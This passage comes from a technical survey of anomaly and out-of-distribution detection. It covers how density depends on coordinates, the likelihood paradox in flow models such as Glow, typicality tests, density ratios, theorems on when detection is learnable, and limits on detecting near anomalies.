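integrated from 0 to the old value x_D. This stretches space by a factor of p/s at each point, and dividing p by that factor leaves s. The bars are a one-dimensional case. Choosing s = 1 gives the coordinate x², and choosing s = 1/(2x²) gives x⁴. Some coordinate system therefore produces any ranking of the inputs that such a score can express.

Requiring coordinates in which the normal data follow a standard distribution, such as a Gaussian, does not avoid this problem. The second proposition shows that in two or more dimensions, for any two points inside the region, some continuous and invertible change of coordinates swaps the densities of the two points but leaves the overall distribution unchanged. To build it, Le Lan and Dinh first map the distribution to a uniform one. They then rotate a small area that contains both points, turning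 it less and less towards the edge, so that the points trade places and nothing outside moves. The rotation preserves volume, so the distribution stays uniform, and reversing the first step restores the original distribution. A point near the centre of a Gaussian can therefore change places with a point far out in its tail.

Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that nobody is likely to use such contrived coordinates by accident. Their practical concern is that ordinary image coordinates also depend on choices made without anomaly detection in mind, such as how manufacturers tune a camera sensor or how a dataset's creators shrink its pictures.

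One example is an image of 15,625 pixels whose exact distribution is known. About one pixel in 1,000 is white, one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, and the rest are shades of black. To most people the white pixels look like the anomalies, but white and black have the same density of about 0.001, because white occupies a colour range with a volume of 1 while the blacks are spread over a volume of 1,000. The dark grey has a density of 0.0001, so a density threshold can flag the grey pixels alone, but it can't flag the white ones without also flagging the black.

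This answer is not simply wrong, because the grey pixels are the rarest. People pick out the white pixels because they are far from all the others in brightness, and density does not account for distance. A user who cares about distance has to build it into the detector.

### House numbers that look more normal than the training images

Density models of images fail in a more surprising way. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles. Glow is a flow model, a neural network that transforms images invertibly into points from a Gaussian and computes each image's density with the change-of-variables formula. The standard measure for such models is bits per dimension, the surprisal in bits divided by the number of values in the image. A lower figure means a higher density, which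 this literature usually calls likelihood.

Glow averaged 3.386 bits per dimension on its training images and 3.464 on new CIFAR-10 images, but only 2.389 on photographs of house numbers. Over 3,072 dimensions, the gap of about 1.07 bits in average surprisal corresponds to a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times as high for the house numbers. A detector that flags low densities would therefore rate the house numbers as more normal than the new CIFAR-10 images. Yet none of the images the model generates look like house numbers.

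Two other kinds of density model also assigned higher density to the house numbers than to CIFAR-10, and models trained on pictures of clothing assigned higher density to handwritten digits than to clothing. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10. Images of a single colour had the highest density of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

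Nalisnick and colleagues noticed that images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel value as CIFAR-10 images, but their pixel values vary less. A bell curve fitted to widely scattered data is highest in the middle, so it gives tightly clustered data near the middle a higher density than it gives the data it was fitted to. An approximate calculation for a simplified version of Glow predicted the same effect, whatever the model's learned parameters. As a check, they moved the pixels of ordinary images towards mid-grey, and the likelihood rose. This explains which images score well, but it leaves open whether the model's density is wrong or whether high density is the wrong criterion for normality.

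### Typical sets

One answer is that high density is not a reliable sign that an input came from the training distribution. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) uses a high-dimensional Gaussian as its main example. With 3,072 dimensions and unit variance in each, the density is highest at the centre, but almost every sample lies between 53 and 58 units away. The density at the centre is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density at that distance, but there is so little volume near the centre that samples practically never land there. If the centre is an all-grey image, that image has the highest density even though the source will practically never produce it.

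This suggests flagging inputs whose surprisal is unusually low as well as those whose surprisal is unusually high. Let A(x) be the surprisal of an input and H its average over the distribution, called the entropy. For single inputs, the typical set contains every x with

|A(x) − H| ≤ ε,

where ε is a chosen margin. Nalisnick and colleagues estimate H from the training images and set ε from held-out normal images. Their test can also average the surprisal over a batch of inputs. It caught several of the difficult anomalies, but its success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically from one density model to another. They also note that the test can fail when the anomalies' own typical set falls inside that of the model.

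If this account is right, a model may be accurate even though a likelihood threshold fails. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) reach the same conclusion in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*.

Zhang and colleagues object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹³. A narrow typical set excludes this sequence because it contains only sequences with about 75 heads. Each sequence with exactly 75 heads is nearly a trillion times less probable than all heads, but sequences with about 75 heads are so numerous that the tosses usually produce one of them. Replacing one sequence in the typical set with all heads gives a set that is the same size and slightly more probable, so being small and highly probable does not single out the typical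 set. A user may have good reason to be suspicious of 100 heads, but that reason comes from an idea of what might have gone wrong, such as a two-headed coin.

A typical-set test also depends on the choice of coordinates. In coordinates that make the distribution uniform, every input has the same surprisal, so the test flags nothing.

### Errors in the estimated density

Zhang and colleagues expect an image of a house number to have zero density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution, so they blame errors in the models' estimates instead. They use a small example to show how a model can make such an error and still look excellent.

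Suppose that the normal distribution is uniform over a million possible inputs, and that the anomalies are 10,000 others. A model assigns 1% of the probability to the anomalies and 99% to the normal inputs, spread evenly within each group. Each anomaly then has a probability of 10⁻⁶, while each normal input has 0.99 × 10⁻⁶. The model therefore rates every anomaly as more probable than every normal input. Neither its samples nor its average surprisal on normal data, the usual measure of fit, would reveal the error, because 99% of the samples are normal and the average surprisal is only 0.01 above the minimum of 13.82. If there were only 100 anomalies, assigning them 0.01% of the probability would be enough to make them as probable as the normal inputs, and would raise the average surprisal by only about 0.0001.

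In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) develop this idea for continuous data. They observe that simple images lie near a surface of lower dimension than complex ones because simple images vary in fewer ways. In their example, the normal data form a thin sheet and the anomalies a thin thread, and the model puts a fraction δ of its probability on the thread. If both are thinner than about δ times their length, the density is higher at the thread's centre than at the sheet's. With δ at one in a million, the model would almost never generate an anomaly despite the higher density there, because the thread has so little volume.

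This also explains why the failure doesn't occur with images more complex than the training data. A high density over their larger region would require a lot of probability, and the model would then generate such images. Kamkari and colleagues therefore accept an input as normal only if its density is high and the model's density around it extends in enough dimensions. Their method matched or beat the best existing results obtained with the same kinds of model. Their account doesn't by itself explain why the narrow region of high density should contain house numbers. They point to earlier findings that flow models concentrate on local pixel patterns, which very different photographs can share.

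The estimation-error view also explains why the typicality test works. If a model is known to give some anomalies too much density, flagging unusually high densities corrects for that mistake. The test's success therefore doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Whether the supports overlap

Le Lan and Dinh offer a third explanation. They argue that a density threshold depends on an unstated assumption about the representation, so it could fail even with a perfect model. Zhang and colleagues hold that a perfect model would succeed, but the two papers start from different assumptions about the support, the region where a distribution can produce inputs.

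Zhang and colleagues assume that normal images and house numbers have separate supports. A perfect model then gives every normal image a higher density than any house number, even after a change of coordinates, because dividing by a stretching factor keeps zero densities at zero and positive densities positive. Le Lan and Dinh assume that the density is positive everywhere, so a change of coordinates can arbitrarily raise or lower the density of any input.

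They defend their assumption by pointing out that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the images makes the density positive everywhere. This removes the guarantee that comes from exact zeros. But with so little noise, the true density of a house number under CIFAR-10 could still be extremely small in ordinary pixel coordinates, and a threshold on that density could still work. The noise argument therefore doesn't show that a perfect model would rank the images as Glow does. Zhang and colleagues consider overlap implausible because it would make perfect separation of the two datasets impossible, but the unavoidable error might be far too small to notice.

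Nobody knows the true density of CIFAR-10, so the models' densities can't be compared with it directly. Some indirect evidence suggests that the models are at least partly responsible for the problem. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which replacing Glow's convolutional layers, which process neighbouring pixels together, improved detection on the difficult pairs even though it made the model's likelihoods worse. They also trained one of the other density models to give low density to chosen anomalies, and it still fit normal images well. That kind of model can therefore avoid the mistake on those anomalies, but ordinary training does not lead it to do so.

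*Resultant* (2024) calls the failure unresolved and points out that differences in image complexity cannot explain it when both datasets are about equally complex. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, restores the expected ranking by distorting inputs more the less they resemble a stored set of normal examples. The improvement persists even when the flow model receives only noise in place of the image, so any information the likelihood then carries about the image must come from the comparison with the stored examples.

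### Density ratios

A density ratio removes the dependence on coordinates. Instead of the training density p(x), the detector uses

p(x) / b(x),

where b is a second density called the background distribution, and flags inputs for which the ratio is low. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels.

For the bars, suppose the background is uniform in width, so that b(x) = 1 and the ratio of training density to background density is 2x. In the stiffness coordinate x⁴, the training density is 1/(2x²) and the background density is 1/(4x³), so the ratio is still 2x. All three inspectors would now agree that the narrow bar is more anomalous.

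But they would have to agree on the background first. If it were uniform in x⁴, its density in terms of width would be 4x³, and the ratio would be 1/(2x²), which makes the wide bar more anomalous in every coordinate system. The first and third inspectors got these rankings from density alone. Thresholding the density is therefore the same as thresholding a ratio whose background is uniform in the detector's coordinates. Using a ratio makes the choice of background explicit, and Le Lan and Dinh describe that choice as a guess about how the anomalies are distributed.

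Zhang and colleagues list several such guesses that researchers have made for images: a model trained on altered copies of the normal images, a general-purpose image compressor, and a model trained on a large, varied collection of pictures. The compressor implicitly gives simple images a high background probability because it can store them in few bits. This lowers the ratio for images of house numbers and helps correct their misleadingly high likelihood.

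Digital images are a partial exception to the coordinate problem. There are finitely many of them, so each has a probability instead of a density, and relabelling them doesn't change that probability. But someone still has to decide which images count as distinct. Storing colours more coarsely merges many images into one and adds up their probabilities, which can change how images rank. Le Lan and Dinh make the same point about text, where an input's probability depends on how the designer divides it into tokens, the units a language model processes.

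## Assumptions under which detection can be learned

Learning theorists study which restrictions on the anomalies make a guarantee about detection possible. So far, the results show that knowing the anomalies are at least a minimum distance from normal inputs helps, while knowing only that they are close to normal inputs does not.

### What it means for detection to be learnable

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend their 2022 conference paper. They start from a domain space, which is a list of every pair of normal and anomaly distributions that the assumptions allow. A learner is a procedure that turns normal examples into a rule for accepting or flagging inputs. It may use the list, but it isn't given the pair that applies, and its examples come only from that pair's normal distribution.

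If a share α of the test inputs are anomalies, the error of a rule h is

R(h) = (1 − α) × false-alarm rate + α × miss rate.

Detection is learnable for a list if some learner gets within any chosen margin of the best possible error, given enough normal examples, whichever pair on the list it faces. Formally, there must be a sequence ε(n) that falls to zero as n grows, such that for every pair

E[R(rule learned from n examples)] − inf R(h) ≤ ε(n).

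Here inf R(h) is the lowest error that the available rules can approach. These rules might be all those that a given neural network can represent. Because the definition compares the learner with the best available rule, a task can be learnable and still have a high error.

If the list contains only one pair and α is known, we can work out the best rule in advance, so there is nothing to learn. Open-world detection is the case where the list contains every pair. Every assumption about anomalies or normal inputs shortens the list.

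### Overlapping supports

Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable for the list of all pairs, unless the available rules all treat every input alike. This is because normal examples don't reveal α, the fraction of inputs that are anomalies. If anomalies have exactly the same distribution as normal inputs, accepting everything gives an error of α, and flagging everything gives 1 − α. The first rule is best if 10% of inputs are anomalies, and the second is best if 90% are. The learner sees the same examples in both cases, so it can't tell which rule to choose, and the wrong choice gives an error of 90% instead of 10%. A partial overlap causes a milder version of the same problem if some available rules avoid false alarms entirely and others avoid misses entirely.

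*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) points out that this argument fails if the learner knows α. Some lists with overlapping supports are then learnable, although the overlap keeps even the lowest possible error above zero.

Fang and colleagues show that overlap can also prevent learning when performance is measured by AUROC, which doesn't depend on α. Suppose that normal inputs are a or b with equal probability, and that one anomaly source always produces a while another always produces b. A score that ranks a as more anomalous gets an AUROC of 75% against the first source, because an anomalous a outranks every normal b and ties with every normal a. Against the second source it gets 25%. Reversing the score swaps the two figures. The normal examples are the same whichever source is active, so no learner can come close to 75%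 against both.

### Disjoint supports

When the supports in a pair don't overlap, a rule that accepts the normal support and flags everything else is perfect. Fang and colleagues call the set of all such pairs the separate space. They find that a learner may still be unable to learn the perfect rule, or even a good one.

Fang and colleagues' result depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the available rules. This measure of complexity is the size of the largest set of points that the rules can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way. Rules that accept one interval on a line have a VC dimension of 2, because no interval can include the outer two of three points and leave out the middle one. In ordinary classification, with labelled examples of both kinds, a finite VC dimension is enough for learning. In the separate space, Fang and colleagues prove that detection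 is not learnable with a finite VC dimension if two mild conditions hold: every input is flagged by at least one available rule, and there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept. Such rules are too simple to fit every shape that a normal support could have.

Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension. Fang and colleagues study fully connected networks, in which each unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer. They find that some such network makes detection learnable in the separate space if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite, in which case sufficiently larger networks also work. The same condition applies to several common detectors that compute a score from a network's outputs, including the one that uses the highest class probability.

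A finite number of inputs helps because the learner can memorise them. With disjoint supports, no normal example can also be an anomaly, so the learner can accept exactly the inputs it has seen. This rule misses no anomalies, and its false-alarm rate falls as the learner sees more of the possible normal inputs. The rule fails on continuous measurements because exact repeats almost never occur, so it would flag nearly every new normal input.

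The number of possible digital images is finite, so the positive half of the result applies to them, but it has little practical value. If normal images were spread evenly over half of the 10⁷³⁹⁸ or so possible images of CIFAR-10's size, a detector that memorised its training data would need about three times as many examples as there are normal images to bring the false-alarm rate down to 5%.

Garov and Chaudhuri examine whether a more lenient definition would help. The definition above, which they call uniform learnability, requires a single number of examples that is enough for every pair on the list. In non-uniform learnability, the learner decides from the data when it has enough examples. It must eventually stop and reach its target error with a stated probability, but nobody can say in advance how many examples it will need.

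They prove that the separate space is not learnable even in this weaker sense, and even if every conceivable rule is available. Suppose that normal inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that all anomalies are at 1.01, and that the learner stops after M examples. Now suppose instead that normal inputs avoid a tiny interval somewhere between 0 and 1, and that every anomaly falls at a single point y inside it. If the interval is narrow enough, M examples would almost certainly fail to reveal it. A learner that accepts y misses every anomaly in the second case. But the interval could be anywhere, so to be safe the learner would have to flag most points between 0 and 1, and in the first case it would then flag most normal inputs.

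Garov and Chaudhuri show that every learner has an expected error of at least α(1 − α) on some pair, even though a perfect rule exists for each pair. When 10% of the data are anomalies, this bound is 9%. A detector that accepts everything has an error of 10%, so learning from examples can reduce the worst-case error by at most one percentage point.

The same construction disproves a conjecture that Garov and Chaudhuri attribute to the 2022 conference paper. The conjecture is that detection is learnable if the available rules have a finite VC dimension and include, for each pair, one that nearly minimises both false alarms and misses. In the construction, a rule that accepts everything except the point y is perfect. Rules of this form have a VC dimension of 1, but no learner succeeds.

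Fang and colleagues prove that a related condition, compatibility, is necessary and sufficient for learning when inputs are bounded and the list contains finitely many normal distributions. Compatibility means that, for each normal distribution, a single available rule comes close to minimising both kinds of error against all the anomaly distributions paired with it. A factory has such a finite list if the only uncertainty about normal inputs is which of six known products is on the line, and the learner can work that out from examples. With infinitely many normal distributions, compatibility isn't enough. In the construction above, rules that flag one whole interval satisfy it and have a VC dimension of 2, but the learner still can't find the interval.

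All these impossibility results concern the worst pair on the list. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do better in practice because real data have helpful properties and nobody chooses the distributions to defeat the learner. They then examine which properties would be enough for detection to be learned. The table gives their results, all of which also assume disjoint supports.

| Additional assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
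|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Supports more than a known distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the normal support has a known maximum width |
| Normal or anomaly density is smooth, to a known degree | Yes | Yes, if the normal support has a known maximum width |
| Normal support is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| Normal support is convex and the normal distribution has a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions, even with a known maximum width |

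### A known gap

Most of the positive results come from one idea, which Garov and Chaudhuri call the maximal zero-risk procedure:

1. Collect normal examples.
2. Find every pair on the list whose normal support contains all of them.
3. Accept an input only if it lies outside the anomaly support in every one of those pairs.

The true pair is always among those found in step 2, so the procedure never accepts an anomaly. However, it may flag many normal inputs.

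Suppose that inputs are points on a line, the normal examples are at 0, 1 and 3, and anomalies are always more than 0.5 away from the normal support. The procedure accepts everything from −0.5 to 1.5 and from 2.5 to 3.5. The point 1.4 cannot be an anomaly because it is only 0.4 from a normal example. The point 2 might be an anomaly, because 0, 1 and 3 could be the only normal inputs.

If the known gap is 0.1, the procedure accepts only −0.1 to 0.1, 0.9 to 1.1 and 2.9 to 3.1. As the gap shrinks to zero, the accepted region shrinks to the three examples, and the procedure flags practically every new input. It then becomes the memorising rule, which fails for continuous measurements.

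With a gap of τ, the procedure scores each input by its distance to the nearest training example and flags it if the distance exceeds τ. Conformal calibration would set this threshold to limit false alarms, but here the assumed gap sets it and rules out misses. The operator can still estimate the false-alarm rate from held-out normal examples. A non-uniform learner can use the same estimate to stop collecting examples once few fresh normal ones fall outside the accepted region.

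The guarantee depends on an accurate value of τ. If an anomaly can occur at 1.3, a detector that assumes a gap of 0.5 will miss it every time, and more normal examples won't reveal the error. The gap, like any distance, also depends on the representation. Garov and Chaudhuri consider a gap plausible when anomalies differ from normal inputs in category or style, or when a suitably trained network supplies the features. These conditions don't determine the gap's size.

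Uniform learnability also requires a limit on how widely normal inputs can spread. Garov and Chaudhuri prove this with a version of the "no free lunch" theorem, a standard result about what cannot be learned without assumptions. Take 3N points, each more than τ from the others, and suppose that 2N of them are normal and N are anomalous, with equal probability within each group. The learner doesn't know which points are normal. After N examples, it has seen at most N of the normal points and can't tell the rest from the anomalies. Accepting all the unseen points misses every anomaly, which gives an error of α, while flagging them all flags at least half of the normal inputs, which gives an error of at least (1 − α)/2. The expected error is therefore at least the smaller of the two. An unbounded line has room for any number of such points, so no fixed number of examples is enough.

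If the normal support has a diameter of less than R, a fixed number of examples does suffice. The proof divides the space into cubes whose diagonal is τ. One example anywhere in a cube is enough for the procedure to accept the whole cube, so the learner needs an example in every cube that holds an appreciable share of normal inputs. In d dimensions there are fewer than M = (2√d × R/τ)ᵈ cubes, and

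(M/ε) ln(M/δ)

examples keep the error within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With R = 10, τ = 0.5, and ε and δ both 5%, this comes to about 5,300 examples for one measurement per input, 710,000 for two, and 10²⁴ for ten.

These numbers are sufficient, and the true requirement may be far smaller. In the worst case, however, it must grow rapidly with the number of measurements. With ten measurements and the same R and τ, the space can hold about 282 million (7¹⁰) points more than 0.5 apart. By the no-free-lunch argument, for any learner with 94 million examples, some arrangement of normal and anomalous points with 10% anomalies would give an expected error of at least 10%, no better than accepting everything. Real data may be much easier if normal inputs occupy only a small part of the space, since the learner then has fewer cubes to cover.

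### Smooth densities

Anomalies can come arbitrarily close to normal inputs and detection can still be learnable, if their density changes gradually. Garov and Chaudhuri use a condition called Hölder continuity, which requires

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C|x − y|^γ

for a density f and known constants C and γ. If anomalies have such a density and the supports are disjoint, the density is zero at every normal example and can only rise slowly around it. On a line with C = γ = 1, it is at most r at a distance r from the example, so at most r² of all anomalies fall within that distance. A detector that accepts everything within 0.1 of the examples at 0, 1 and 3 would therefore miss at most 3% of anomalies. The learner can make this figure as small as it likes by accepting smaller regions and collecting more examples to fill them.

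The assumption also works if the normal density is the smooth one. Normal inputs must then be sparse near any anomaly, so the learner accepts only regions where examples are plentiful. It wrongly rejects a few normal inputs at the edges of those regions.

Garov and Chaudhuri remark that most standard models of natural data, including the Gaussian, satisfy the smoothness condition. But no anomaly can lie outside a Gaussian's support, so these results don't apply to it. They apply only to densities that fall smoothly to zero and stay there. Measurements of manufactured goods may not have such a density. For example, if an earlier inspection removes every bar wider than 1 centimetre, the density of widths can drop abruptly at that width.

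Fang and colleagues also have a positive result based on densities. They require the density of an equal mixture of normal inputs and anomalies to lie between 1/b and b throughout a region of finite volume. If a perfect rule is also available for every pair and the available rules have limited complexity, detection is learnable. The lower limit, 1/b, means that anomalies must be spread over all the space in the region that normal inputs leave empty. Any unnecessary accepted volume would then include anomalies, so the learner can choose the rule that accepts all the examples and has the smallest accepted volume. This is a strong assumption about anomalies. A type of fraud that always involves the same amount of money would violate it.

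### The shape of the normal region

An assumption about normal inputs alone can also help. A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. If the normal support is convex and anomalies lie outside it, the learner can safely accept the convex hull of the examples, the smallest convex region that contains them. For examples at 0, 1 and 3, the hull runs from 0 to 3. It includes the point 2, which the learner could not safely accept under the gap assumption alone. If the learner also knows the gap is 0.5, it can accept everything from −0.5 to 3.5.

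Convexity is enough for uniform learning on a line, but in a plane it isn't enough even for non-uniform learning. Garov and Chaudhuri describe a disc in which nearly all normal inputs lie exactly on the circular edge. The convex hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the edge only at its corners, so it excludes nearly all new normal inputs.

If the normal distribution has a density, the edge of the disc has zero probability, because it has no area. With enough examples, the hull therefore covers almost all normal inputs. But most normal inputs could lie in a thin band just inside the edge, and the thinner the band, the more examples the learner needs. No fixed number of examples is enough for every such distribution, even if the learner knows the size of the disc.

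Convexity is a poor assumption for photographs represented as pixels. The average of two insect photographs is a double exposure, which BugID's cameras would not normally produce. Convexity could be more reasonable for a few physical measurements, or for features chosen to make it hold.

More recent work considers normal regions of other shapes. In *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study learners that are trained on examples from inside an unknown region and must also recognise what lies outside it. They note that detection with a single normal class can take this form. The learner is given the kind of region, such as a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. It can accept the intersection of all regions of that kind that contain the examples. For rectangles, this is the smallest rectangle around the examples. Like the zero-risk procedure,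 this method never accepts an anomaly.

Ben-David and colleagues cite an older theorem that uniform learning is possible if and only if the intersections of finitely many such regions have a finite VC dimension. Rectangles meet this condition because the intersection of rectangles is also a rectangle. Half-planes, the regions on one side of a straight line, do not meet it because their intersections can be polygons with any number of sides. Half-planes have a VC dimension of only 3 and are easy to learn from examples of both sides. With examples from one side only, the intersection of all the half-planes that contain them is their convex hull, and using the hull as the learned region can fail badly, as in the case of the disc with a crowded edge.

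The new results concern learners that must return a region of the expected kind, and the intersection may not be one. Ben-David and colleagues prove that such learners can succeed if and only if the regions have a finite VC dimension and satisfy a further condition. For every tolerance η > 0, there must be a number M such that, for any set of examples, the learner can list M regions that all contain the examples, with no point outside the intersection belonging to more than a fraction η of them. A learner that picks a region from this list at random accepts any particular anomaly with a probability of at most η. For some kinds of region, no learner succeeds without this random choice.

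According to Ben-David and colleagues, a mild smoothness condition on the distributions also makes it possible to learn every class of regions with finite VC dimension, including half-planes. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) develops this approach.

### Closeness without a gap

A gap is a lower limit on the distance between anomalies and normal inputs, whereas near-distribution detection assumes an upper limit. An upper limit does not rule out the construction that defeats every learner in the separate space, because the anomalies in it are already close enough to meet any reasonable limit. They are either at 1.01, just beyond the normal inputs, or inside a tiny interval between them.

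An upper limit doesn't enlarge the accepted region in the interval example either. Suppose the learner knows that anomalies are more than 0.5 but no more than 1 away from the normal support. An input at 10 could still be an anomaly, even though the nearest example is at 3, because there could be normal inputs at 9.2 that the learner has not yet seen. The procedure therefore still accepts only −0.5 to 1.5 and 2.5 to 3.5.

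The term "far" can mislead, because Fang and colleagues use it whenever a gap of some fixed size, however small, separates anomalies from normal inputs. Anomalies that look very similar to normal inputs can therefore still count as far. Suppose that normal parts have scratches of up to 1 millimetre and the factory wants to catch scratches longer than 2 millimetres. If no scratches fall in between, a detector that measures scratch length can use the 1-millimetre gap, even though a defective part looks almost the same as a normal one.

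Fang and colleagues call the theory of near anomalies an open question and warn that some near tasks may have overlapping supports. The smoothness results of Garov and Chaudhuri partly answer it, since they allow anomalies at any distance from normal inputs. But these results require a known limit on how quickly a density can rise, and assuming that anomalies are close to normal inputs doesn't provide one.

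## What changes when anomalies are assumed to lie near the training data

An operator who assumes that anomalies lie near the training data must choose a measure of nearness. Researchers use several, and an anomaly can be near under one measure and far under another. The choice matters because only some versions of the assumption let the operator calculate how many anomalies a detector will catch.

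### What "near" can mean

In the most literal sense, an anomaly is near if it lies within a distance r of some normal input. This distance depends on how the inputs are represented. Measured pixel by pixel, moving an insect slightly to the left can change a photograph more than replacing the insect with a related species in the same position.

Nearness can also describe whole distributions. A common measure is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to the same set of inputs:

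TV(P, Q) = max |P(S) − Q(S)|, over all sets S.

The total variation distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if their supports do not overlap. Suppose every normal bar from a machine is exactly 1 centimetre wide and every defective bar is 1.001 centimetres wide. The widths are almost the same, but the total variation distance is 1. Now suppose a faulty source sends normal bars 99% of the time and shoes the other 1%. A shoe is nothing like a bar, but the source's total variation distance from the training distribution is only 0.01.

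Unlike density, total variation distance stays the same under any invertible change of coordinates, but it can shrink when a representation discards information. If a camera can't resolve a thousandth of a centimetre, the normal and defective bars look identical to the detector, and the distance falls from 1 to 0.

Image researchers often call an anomaly near if its category resembles the normal ones. But whether an anomaly is near then depends on the kind of resemblance used. For example, a hoverfly looks like a wasp, but biologists classify it as a fly.

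Another approach measures how easily a classifier confuses anomalies with normal inputs. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, score an image by how much an ensemble of trained classifiers disagrees about it, and state that this score depends on both the training data and the model. Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, instead measure how accurately a classifier separates anomalies from normal inputs after training on labelled examples of both. With equal numbers of each, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, so either quantity determines the other. A real classifier may be less accurate than this, and training it requires a collection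 of anomalies.

The term "near-anomaly" sometimes refers to inputs that are still normal. *Early Failure Prediction from Near-Anomaly Detection* (Billet, Travé-Massuvès and colleagues, 2026) uses it for circuit boards that lie inside the normal support but close to its edge, and so may fail later. Flagging such a board is a false alarm under the definition of an anomaly used here, though the factory may want the warning. Billet and colleagues had no labelled cases, so they tested their method on synthetic ones.

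Their method relies on a score built from polynomials up to a chosen degree n. The score grows much faster with n for inputs outside the support than for inputs well inside it. For an input at a distance δ outside a support of diameter D, the theorem's lower bound on the score includes the factor

2^(δn/(δ + D)).

If δ is 1% of D, this factor is only about 1.03 at degree n = 5, and n must rise by 101 to double it. The actual score may grow faster than the bound, but the theorem guarantees little about anomalies just outside the edge unless the degree is very high.

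### A detection rate for stated anomalies

If the operator can state which distributions the anomalies may come from, anyone can compute a detection rate for each one. In the simplest example, each input is a single measurement, normal inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the false-alarm rate is 5%.

Suppose first that anomalies follow the same curve as normal inputs, moved up by 1. A one-sided test flags inputs above 1.64, which 5% of normal inputs exceed. It catches 26% of the anomalies, and no other test with a 5% false-alarm rate catches more. An operator who doesn't know whether the shift is up or down might prefer a two-sided test, which flags inputs above 1.96 or below −1.96. This test also has a 5% false-alarm rate but catches only 17% of the anomalies, nine percentage points fewer than the test that uses the direction of the shift.

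Now suppose that the anomalies have a mean of 0 but half the normal spread, as might happen when a sensor starts to stick near its usual reading. They are so concentrated in the middle that the two-sided test flags less than 0.01% of them, far below the 5% of normal inputs it flags. The best test for these anomalies flags inputs between −0.063 and 0.063. The table gives the detection rates of the three tests.

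| Anomalies | Above 1.64 | Beyond ±1.96 | Within ±0.063 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted up by 1 | 26% | 17% | 3% |
| Shifted down by 1 | 0.4% | 17% | 3% |
| Centred at 0, half the spread | 0.05% | Under 0.01% | 10% |
| Shifted up by 10 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | Under 0.01% |

The last row shows that a guarantee about near anomalies doesn't cover far ones, even if those look easier to catch. The test that flags inputs closest to 0 is the best available for the half-spread anomalies, yet it accepts 10 and 1,000 as normal. Similarly, the one-sided test accepts −1,000.

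A guarantee also requires the stated set to have a lower limit. If anomalies are shifted up by at least 1, the one-sided test catches at least 26% of them, because larger shifts are easier to detect. If the operator says only that the shift is at most 1, the set includes a shift of 0.01, which the test catches 5.1% of the time. The minimum gap in Garov and Chaudhuri's learnability theorems likewise makes a guarantee possible.

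### A ceiling on the detection rate

When anomalies are near in total variation distance, no detector can catch many of them without also raising many false alarms. The inputs that a detector flags form a set. The detection rate is the probability that the anomaly distribution gives to this set, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that the training distribution gives to it. Total variation distance is the largest difference possible for any set, so

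detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + TV.

For the upward shift of 1, the distance is 0.38. At a 5% false-alarm rate, no detector that judges each point separately can catch more than 43% of these anomalies, however much data it was trained on. If an operator assumes that the distance is at most 0.1, the same argument gives a limit of 15%.

The ceiling is often higher than any test can reach. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best test for the upward shift catches 26% of the anomalies. It reaches the ceiling only with the threshold at 0.5, where it catches 69% at a false-alarm rate of 31%. The half-spread anomalies have a distance of 0.32, which gives a ceiling of 37% at a 5% false-alarm rate, but no test catches more than 10% of them at that rate. This is because their density is never more than twice the normal density, so a set that contains 5% of normal inputs contains at most 10% of the anomalies.

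Discarding information lowers the ceiling. If the detector receives the size of each measurement but not its sign, the distance for the upward shift falls from 0.38 to 0.21, and the ceiling falls to 26%. The two-sided test ignores the sign, and no test that uses only the size can do better than its 17%.

Anomalies that are near the training data only in input distance are not necessarily subject to such a ceiling. An instrument that can measure the difference can detect all the bars of 1.001 centimetres. A poor result on anomalies that look like normal inputs may therefore be due to the instrument, the features or the detector rather than a limit on what is possible.

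### Nearby regions can be large

Even if anomalies are assumed to lie near the training data, the region to check is usually large when each input has many measurements. If normal inputs fill a ball in 100 dimensions, a ball with a radius 10% larger has 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, times the volume, so nearly all of the larger ball lies in the thin shell where the near anomalies would be. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, enlarging the radius by 1% multiplies the volume by about 19 trillion.

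A region's volume depends on the coordinates, as density does, and a large volume doesn't always make anomalies hard to detect. A detector given the exact radius of the ball could catch every anomaly in the shell by measuring the distance from the centre. The difficulty is that anomalies can depart from the normal inputs in many directions, and a test collection can sample only a few of them.

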